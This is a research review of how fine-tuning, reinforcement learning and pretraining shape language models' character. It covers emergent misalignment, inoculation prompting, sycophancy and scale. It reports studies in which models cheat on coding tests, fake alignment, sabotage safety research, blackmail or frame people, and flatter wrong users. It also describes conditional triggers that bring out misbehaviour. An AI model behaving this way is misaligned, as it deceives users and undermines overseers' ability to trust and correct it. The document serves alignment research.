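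It is also unclear what counts as a persona. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the word for stable, coherent sets of dispositions and suggests that many of the characters a model can play may not qualify. In *ANIMASK* (2026), models playing characters in simulated stories often made the same decisions as they did without a character to play. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, but at a point that called for force, the model playing her chose caution, as it did when it wasn't playing her. Supporters of the theory can reply that the Assistant persona was influencing the model's decisions, but a model that describes a character accurately still may not act like it.

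In *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock accepts the theory as roughly true of current models but argues that it will fail for much more capable ones. He compares pretraining to a market in which the traders who predict text well get rich. A little fine-tuning only moves money between traders who are already rich, so it can find "helpful" quickly. Long reasoning is different because a model can learn to produce an answer, write "wait", try another and pick the best, and none of those steps belongs to a character. The character affects only which answers come up and which one the model picks.

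Bostock expects large amounts of reinforcement learning to improve this search until the model knows things that no character in its training text knew. The text contains no example of a kind superintelligence, so the model would have to extrapolate, and he sees no reason why training on programming exercises would extend a good character's values in the way the character would by reflecting on them. One reply was that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. Another was that motives strengthened throughout training should persist as the model improves. On that view, the danger is a character that was resentful or hollow from the start and stops hiding it once it has power.

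Marks and colleagues think that as developers scale up later training, the theory could plausibly stay as useful as it has been or become much less useful. More training would give networks more chances to learn goals that belong to no character, and work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories at once, might be hard to learn by adapting a character. But they noticed no weakening of the theory during 2025, when later training grew substantially. Reward-seeking in o3 is a harder case, because the model's growing attention to graders could mean either that the calculating trainee was becoming more influential or that reinforcement learning was building a habit that belonged to no character. Training on stories about honest trainees might change the trainee character, but there is much less reason to expect it to change such a habit.

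## What narrow fine-tuning experiments show about preferred generalisations

Researchers can test whether training builds a single habit or changes a model's whole character by fine-tuning the model on one narrow kind of behaviour and then asking it about other subjects. The training examples fit at least two rules equally well, one that applies only to the subject of the examples and one that applies to every subject. The model's answers on other subjects indicate which rule training tends to produce.

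### Insecure code and bad character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which the assistant always answered coding requests with insecure code that nobody had asked for, and gave no warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment.

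In a control set, the users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the original tests found no broad misbehaviour in models trained on it. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misbehaviour. The effect seems to have depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it, as Marks and colleagues would expect. They also mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

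In these cases, the prior for staying close to the starting model favours the narrow rule, which leaves answers about medicine and history unchanged. The prior for short descriptions can instead favour the broad rule, because "be malicious" is shorter than "be malicious, but only when writing code". The training loss covers only the coding examples, so it doesn't penalise changes anywhere else.

Ordinary examples can supply that penalty. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with helpful answers to everyday requests. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. But when the prompt included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 per cent, and it was still 22 per cent when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code. The model had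 apparently learned the broad rule with a condition attached, instead of the narrow rule, because the misbehaviour that the formatting instruction brought out went far beyond security flaws.

A second mixture contained recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. Models trained on insecure code still misbehaved when a prompt looked like code, even after further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. This conditional behaviour resembles Kokotajlo's if-else compromise.

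### Why the broad solution comes more easily

Soligo and colleagues (2026) directly compared a general and a narrow solution and found the general one much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, related work found that a generally misaligned solution consistently achieves a lower loss.

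A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights lowers the loss a lot. Efficiency therefore measures how close a solution is to the starting weights. It is also a rough guide to description length, since a smaller change usually takes fewer bits to record. A solution is stable if the loss stays low when the weights shift a little. Stability roughly indicates volume, because a solution that tolerates such shifts has many other good settings around it. Comparing two solutions reached from the same starting model doesn't require estimating absolute volume. Researchers could run the same comparison on motives by training one copy of a model towards a rater's approval and another towards the intended value, on examples that fit both.

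In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to avoid the broad solution. In most cases, the better a model fitted its narrow training data, the more broadly it misbehaved. They also trained a model on risky financial advice under 29 learning-rate schedules. None produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. The schedule test covered only one model and one dataset, but training evidently doesn't find the narrow solution by chance.

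Their other results complicate the idea that training selects a bad character. Two of their training sets came from real answers to chemistry questions on a public website. The most downvoted answers caused broad misbehaviour, but the most upvoted ones also caused some, even though good chemistry answers are little evidence of a bad character. As Zhang and colleagues discuss, some of the effect may come from models forgetting their earlier safety training.

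If so, the behaviour that comes back should depend on pretraining, and there are signs that it does. On the two larger sets of test questions, the fine-tuned models tended to do worst on the questions that the pretrained model answered worst, with an average correlation of about 0.3. The models' internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how harmlessly they answered it afterwards.

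*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment that tested whether pretraining has a causal effect, which a correlation can't show. It used artificial tasks with two versions, one of which stood for misaligned behaviour, and varied the share of that version in pretraining. When the task was easy, the share had little effect on how far narrow misbehaviour spread. When the task was hard, raising the share from 32.5 to 100 per cent increased the spread to other areas, relative to the change on the task itself, from about 0.20 to 0.37. The paper's proposed explanation is that fine-tuning on hard tasks relies on representations that the model built in pretraining.

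### The same answers with a different reason

A model can learn different things from the same answer, depending on the reason for giving it. Inoculation prompting uses this by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training but not afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the method on two harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both traits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

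The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three training sets: insecure code, cheating on simple tasks, and odd tastes in art, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced its broad misbehaviour afterwards, though it still learned the narrow behaviour. A longer prompt, which included a statement that the model's code often contained subtle errors, also worked. As a control, they replaced that statement with a remark that users often ask for code, and the new prompt did not reduce the broad misbehaviour.

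Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 by default and 9 in 10 when the prompt asks for Spanish. The surprise falls from about 10 bits to 0.15, so training puts little pressure on the model to answer in Spanish by default.

They tested this by teaching a small model to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt named it Bob, then training it on Spanish answers in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" prevented the model from learning Spanish as a default about as well as the explicit instruction did. The equivalent test, with a character called Alice who wrote in capitals, worked less well. So a prompt can work through what the model already associates with it, but not reliably.

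Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar pattern in other experiments. In one, every training example was a program that cheated by returning the answer to a visible test, yet with two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. They also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before any training. In four of five cases, instructions that brought it out more strongly tended to be better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the starting model did not follow the instructions.

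Instructing the medical chatbot to answer as this particular rater would like, mistakes included, might weaken the link between the rater's error and the chatbot's default motive. The chatbot would then be following instructions when it gave the answer about antibiotics. Harris and colleagues apply much the same principle by describing the judge in each training example.

However, Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring the misbehaviour back, even when they had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

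### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In these experiments, researchers wrote or selected the bad examples. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic case in which models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. A prompt that presented cheating as acceptable prevented most of this.

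Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hinted at ways to cheat. Misbehaviour in unrelated scenarios rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. When the prompt described cheating as aligned behaviour, the model cheated just as much but scored about as well on the unrelated scenarios as models that had never learned to cheat.

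The evidence on inoculation in reinforcement learning is mixed, though. Another open replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom, found no measurable benefit. A reader of the post noted that a prompt asking the model to cheat had produced the most misbehaviour on average, but that most of the rates were low and the error bars fairly wide.

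The wider misbehaviour that accompanies cheating doesn't fit well with the idea that the model is pursuing reward. In one of Jose and Stastny's scenarios, the model can invent a legal violation by a colleague so that its employer will expand the AI's role. A reward-seeker would have no reason to do this unless it guessed that a grader would approve, but a model that had taken on the character of a cheat might well do it.

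Jose and Stastny also tried to change the meaning of cheating before the model learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged in a debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

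A second set of documents claimed that models that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat had no such effect on the original model, but it made the model trained on these documents focus much more on consequences in its moral reasoning. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, at least at this scale. A model's statements about a concept may therefore be a poor guide to how that concept will affect later training.

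### Stories and principles before fine-tuning

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems, and a model may learn from them how an AI assistant is likely to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

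| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the third model's 51 per cent needn't mean that it had learned to prefer misbehaviour. The last row is much stronger evidence, especially because the effect extended to questions that the documents hadn't covered. The effect also survived fine-tuning. When a prompt asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the fourth model chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time and the first model 34 per cent.

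After fine-tuning, the model previously trained on text about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make a model easier to train away from it. If they are right, making an unwanted concept more salient can sometimes help developers. But the documents about good behaviour did not protect models from emergent misalignment, and none of the models was trained with the kind of reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

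In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. As with inoculation, the reason given for an action strongly affected what the model learned.

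Conversations in which the assistant advised a *user* about an ethical dilemma worked equally well with about 1/28 as much text. They also improved the model's behaviour more in a wider test, which is better evidence of a general change than success on scenarios like those in training. But the quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

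Kutasov and colleagues think when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

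Other results, such as the fading effects of OpenAI's documents, are less encouraging. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (*It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026) found that models trained on a constitution still learned to break its rules when later training rewarded this, and that the reason given for the rules made little difference. How long written principles last may depend on whether later rewards are consistent with them.

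### Reward models with tastes of their own

The rewards can also reflect preferences from pretraining, because a reward model usually starts out as a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading public reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. One developer had trained two of these models on the same human preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "freedom". In general, Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. The pretrained Llama and Gemma language models already differed in the same way.

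Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 human comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped closing. With another source of data, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference. A third family, based on Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many comparisons.

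Few human comparisons are likely to turn on love or freedom, so the ratings leave that preference largely undetermined, and the pretrained model supplies the rest. This complicates the view that ratings are evidence competing with a prior. In the formula from Korbak and colleagues, an answer's final odds depend on its starting probability and its reward. If the chatbot and its reward model are built from the same pretrained model, that model's leanings can affect both terms. A pretrained tendency to flatter could then influence the chatbot twice, even if the human raters did not prefer flattery.

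### A user who is always right

Most of these studies contrast good behaviour with bad, so they don't show whether a model would learn to pursue approval, reward or the intended value. An experiment by Wichers and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They fine-tuned the small model Gemma 2B on maths problems to which the user proposed a solution. The assistant praised the user, confirmed the solution and then worked through the problem. The user was always right, so "confirm correct solutions" and "agree with the user" both fitted every example. After training, the model tended to agree with users who were wrong.

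Agreement had an advantage here that it might not have elsewhere. The assistant had to confirm the solution before working through the problem. Agreeing takes no arithmetic, while checking the solution in advance may have been too hard for such a small model. The agreement therefore looks as much like the effect of a speed prior, or of limited ability, as of a preference for approval. It may also have been only a habit.

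Most instructions that told the model during training that the user was correct made it less sycophantic afterwards. With that information in the prompt, the model could agree with the user without learning a general tendency to agree. But "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

This experiment also had no grader whose score could differ from the user's opinion, so it couldn't separate approval from reward. A fuller test would start from a pretrained model, use ratings that fit all three concepts, and then introduce a rater with a new misconception and a scoring rule that departs from what the rater likes. Højmark and colleagues' documents about graders and company leaders cover part of this, but the models they tested had already been through reinforcement learning.

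## How model size and longer training shift the balance

Gemma 2B may have agreed with its users partly because it was too small to check their solutions. A larger model could check them, but it would also be better at working out what the user wanted to hear. "Scale" covers at least four changes that developers usually make together, and each might favour a different concept.

More parameters should sharpen all of a network's concepts, including the truth about colds and the rater's opinion about them. More pretraining text should do the same, and the newest text also contains more about AI assistants and how companies grade them, which should strengthen the reward concept in particular. More reinforcement learning gives small differences in score longer to add up, which favours approval or reward where the scoring has flaws. As in the toy model of reward-seeking, a greater variety of tasks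 favours motives that apply to all of them, including both reward and helpfulness.

### The first measurements

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models short biographies of imaginary users, each followed by a question with two possible answers. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger models sided with the user more often, up to the largest tested, at 52 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning from human ratings did not reduce the tendency and sometimes increased it.

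Wei and colleagues found a similar trend in Google's PaLM models. Agreement with the user's opinion rose by 19.8 per cent between the versions with 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0 per cent at 540 billion. Fine-tuning the smallest model to follow instructions raised agreement by 26.0 per cent, without any human ratings of its answers. The researchers saw no clear reason why size should matter, but suggested in a footnote that larger models may be better at identifying which answer matches the user's opinion. If so, the small models agreed less often because they were worse at identifying that answer, not because they favoured it less.

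Larger models also responded better to training against sycophancy, since evidence against a shortcut does little for a network that has no better concept to use instead. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the models on claims whose truth was unrelated to the user's opinion. The larger models then rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 even when the user endorsed them, while the smallest model accepted them all. The method worked on the 62-billion-parameter model only after the researchers removed training claims that the model couldn't judge by itself.

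*OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* soon challenged the finding about pretrained models. In it, the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the Anthropic tests on OpenAI's pretrained models. Two of them, davinci and davinci-002, agreed with the user about 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Copying Anthropic's prompt more closely changed the figures only slightly. Some of OpenAI's fine-tuned models agreed much more often. Readers wondered whether Anthropic's "pretrained" models had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant, but Perez had said that they hadn't.

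In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model's feedback on arguments became more flattering, and it more often repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem, but it was already sycophantic when this training began. The reward model preferred a persuasive falsehood to a bare correction for 95 per cent of the misconceptions tested, though it usually ranked a correction that explained the mistake above the falsehood. Using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made two kinds of sycophancy less common, so more optimisation does not always increase sycophancy.

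### What is there before the ratings

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with imaginary users on three open models that have saved versions from each stage of training. The table shows how often each version sided with the user.

| Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
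| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across this and two other tests, Yang and colleagues found that models scored at least 92 per cent as high before preference training as after it. That figure slightly overstates the importance of the early stages, because random guessing would score 50 per cent on this test. Measured from that baseline, the pretrained models already show about half of the released models' tendency to agree, and supervised fine-tuning raises that to between 68 and 100 per cent.

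OLMo 3's largest increase in agreeableness came in its final training stage, which used reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Tülu 3 gained only 1.5 points in a similar stage. So more reinforcement learning can make a model more agreeable even when the reward isn't a rater's opinion, but it doesn't always do so.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the earlier disagreement to researchers measuring two different behaviours. The first is deferring to a claim in the question. Every pretrained model tested did this, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. The second is dropping a correct answer when the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while nearly all the fine-tuned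 models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held with low confidence.

A model that tracked only the truth would still give more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger, because that is a sensible way to use evidence. Approval is a likelier explanation when a model defers to the user regardless of its own confidence. When the user named a wrong alternative, the fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models switched to it almost as often on questions where their confidence had been high as on the rest. A habit of giving way would produce the same behavior, though.

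Fine-tuning seems to reuse a model's existing mechanisms for agreeing with wrong answers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares, before and after fine-tuning, the attention heads that make Llama-3.1-8B agree with a wrong answer. The ten strongest heads had an average effect of 0.117 before fine-tuning and 0.118 after.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) suggests that the amount of pretraining matters less than the content of the text. Huang and Cai presented a moral verdict as the model's own, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict than after a neutral remark. In OLMo 3, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just after text containing instructions was added to the training data. In Apertus, another open model, the difference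 stayed low through 15 trillion tokens and rose only with supervised fine-tuning. A third model, K2-Horizon, already yielded to disagreement in its first saved version and showed no trend over the next 52.

### Does a larger model give in less?

A model changes its answer only if the user's push is stronger than the model's lead, meaning how far it prefers the right answer to the wrong one:

lead under pressure = lead before − push

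Suppose the medical chatbot prefers the right answer, "a virus", to "bacteria" by 3 on a natural-log scale, or about 20 to 1. If a user insists on "bacteria" and this reduces the lead by 2, the chatbot still prefers "a virus" by nearly 3 to 1. A smaller model with a lead of 1.5 would switch to "bacteria". Counting changed answers would make the larger model look less sycophantic, though the user's insistence shifted both models' preferences by the same amount.

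*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured both quantities in 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Larger fine-tuned models gave in less often than smaller ones at every level of certainty. Pretrained models showed no clear trend. Their leads grew with size, but so did the typical effect of a push. Fine-tuning made models more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, which again suggests that small models represent the truth too weakly for fine-tuning to build on.

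Increasing size may add less above that range. Yao and colleagues examined models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger pretrained models were little more certain than smaller ones, whereas fine-tuning made models more certain at every size.

Other recent results are mixed. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy among small models that score pictures. *SyPS* (2026) finds that the largest model it tested, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to social cues, but that models with 7 to 14 billion varied widely. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) finds the reverse on hard mathematics, where stronger models followed wrong hints more often. GPT-3.5 never did so on the hard problems, but did on 24 to 32 per cent of easier ones, apparently because a model needs some skill to invent a justification for a wrong answer.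 In the failures the researchers examined, the stronger model typically found the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and gave the hinted answer anyway.

The trend from 2022 and 2023 has therefore not held in general. It has mostly reversed on questions of fact among fine-tuned models. The three models in the table span too narrow a range of sizes to show whether it still holds for opinions, where researchers first saw it.

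### Same size, different training

Developers rarely change only a model's size. For example, when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI attributed the change to how it had trained the model, not to its size. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the version in ChatGPT had by then gone through five major updates. Anyone plotting sycophancy against size would have placed GPT-4o differently depending on which version they tested.

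Huang and Cai show that training after pretraining matters a great deal to which questions make a model give way under pressure, even when two models start from the same pretrained network. They tried to predict which questions would make the released Tülu 3 give way, beyond what they could predict from its behaviour without pressure. Using the version saved after preference training removed 85 per cent of the remaining error, while using a model that other developers had trained from the same starting point removed only 19 per cent. Two such models could have the same average score and fail on different questions.

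Human preference datasets also differ in how much they favor agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three of them. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, the margin was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that if most users in a dataset are right, raters can have good reasons to reward agreement and still teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded, the same ambiguity that misled Gemma 2B.

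*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy grew roughly as a power of the number of preference examples, and that it took at least 75,000 examples to reach the level of the fully trained version. If a company gives its largest model the most preference data, a comparison by size will confound the effect of the data with the effect of the parameters. A fair test would pretrain models of several sizes on the same text and fine-tune them identically.

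### Larger students and weaker teachers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2024) introduced the experiments in which a large model learns from a small model's labels. GPT-4 outperformed its GPT-2-level teacher, so it must have answered correctly on some examples that the teacher had mislabeled. With an extra loss term that encouraged confidence, it came close to GPT-3.5-level performance on language tasks.

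Researchers usually express the result as the share of a performance gap that the student recovers. If the teacher scores 60 and a student trained on correct labels scores 80, a student trained on the teacher's labels that scores 70 has recovered half the gap. BlueDot Impact's *What is weak to strong generalisation* reports that plain methods recovered just over 50 per cent at best, on some language tasks. Recovery was never above 20 per cent when the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is the closest of the three tasks to learning from a rater. Recovery also tended to be lower when the student was much more capable than the teacher, so a larger student is not necessarily better at avoiding its teacher's mistakes.

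Later work has mostly tried to explain why the student outperforms its weaker teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the student has greater capacity, its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or its training stops before it learns the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes theories in which the student does better because it can't fit those errors, and the worse it fits them, the larger the gain.

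The kind of error matters too. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), a well-chosen student's error can always fall faster than its teacher's as data increases if the teacher's mistakes come mainly from random variation in its training sample. If they come mainly from systematic bias, this is possible only in some settings. By analogy, a large model should be good at ignoring a rater's occasional mistakes but less reliable at ignoring a consistent misconception.

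Longer training pushes the student towards copying its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) cites an experiment with image networks in which stopping the student's training early gave better results when data were plentiful, as Wentworth's window would suggest. Size and duration can therefore have opposing effects, since a larger student may start with a better concept of the truth, but longer training may give it more time to learn where its teacher departs from the truth.

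### Do larger models have firmer preferences?

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked many models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes, then tried to assign each outcome a number that would explain the choices. This worked better for more capable models, whose preferences were more internally consistent. The researchers took this as a sign that value systems emerge with scale.

Critics objected that forcing a model to choose can produce a preference it would not otherwise have expressed, and that wording affects the results. Capable models also tend to get more elaborate fine-tuning, which might itself make their answers consistent. Nor can we infer a model's motive from its consistency, because a chatbot that always gave the answer its raters would like best could have coherent preferences if its raters' preferences were coherent.

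### Four forecasts

| Forecast | What it favours | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models predict raters' mistakes better | Approval | Agreement with users' opinions rose with size in PaLM | Larger fine-tuned models give in less on facts |
| Larger models represent truth and values more cleanly | Intended value | The lead of the right answer grows with size | Knowing the truth is not the same as aiming to tell it |
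| More reinforcement learning weakens the influence of pretraining | Whatever scores best | o3 became more responsive to its grader | The clearest evidence comes from one training run |
| Newer text describes AI assistants and their training more fully | Reward or the intended value, depending on the text | Documents about graders and about good AI both change behaviour | Later training can wear the effect away |

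A rough calculation can compare the first two forecasts. In the earlier example, the intended value's 100-bit head start lasted about 1,650 labels when approval predicted half the rater's mistakes, but only about 700 when it predicted them all. The head start would have to grow to about 233 bits to last 1,650 labels against the better predictor. On these assumptions, a cleaner concept of the intended value has a limited benefit, while better prediction of mistakes helps approval with every additional label. A larger model would gain most from raters who make fewer predictable mistakes.

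The third forecast depends on how developers lengthen the training. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model stays fixed, more steps only bring the model closer to the same optimum. Lowering the penalty moves that optimum. The evidence is also mixed on how much fine-tuning can add to what a model learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining text, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

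The fourth forecast is the hardest to test, because each generation of models changes the text that the next one learns from. Marks and colleagues suggest that descriptions of earlier chatbots may gradually form a concept of an AI assistant that later models can build on. Pretrained models may already be less neutral than they were. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares five pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions and singles out Qwen2.5-7B, whose pretrained version follows misleading cues about as often as fine-tuned models do. Conversations with assistants in its training text could be the reason, though nobody has shown this. If so, part of what researchers count as the pretrained model's own preference comes from the fine-tuning of earlier models, including any mistakes their raters made.
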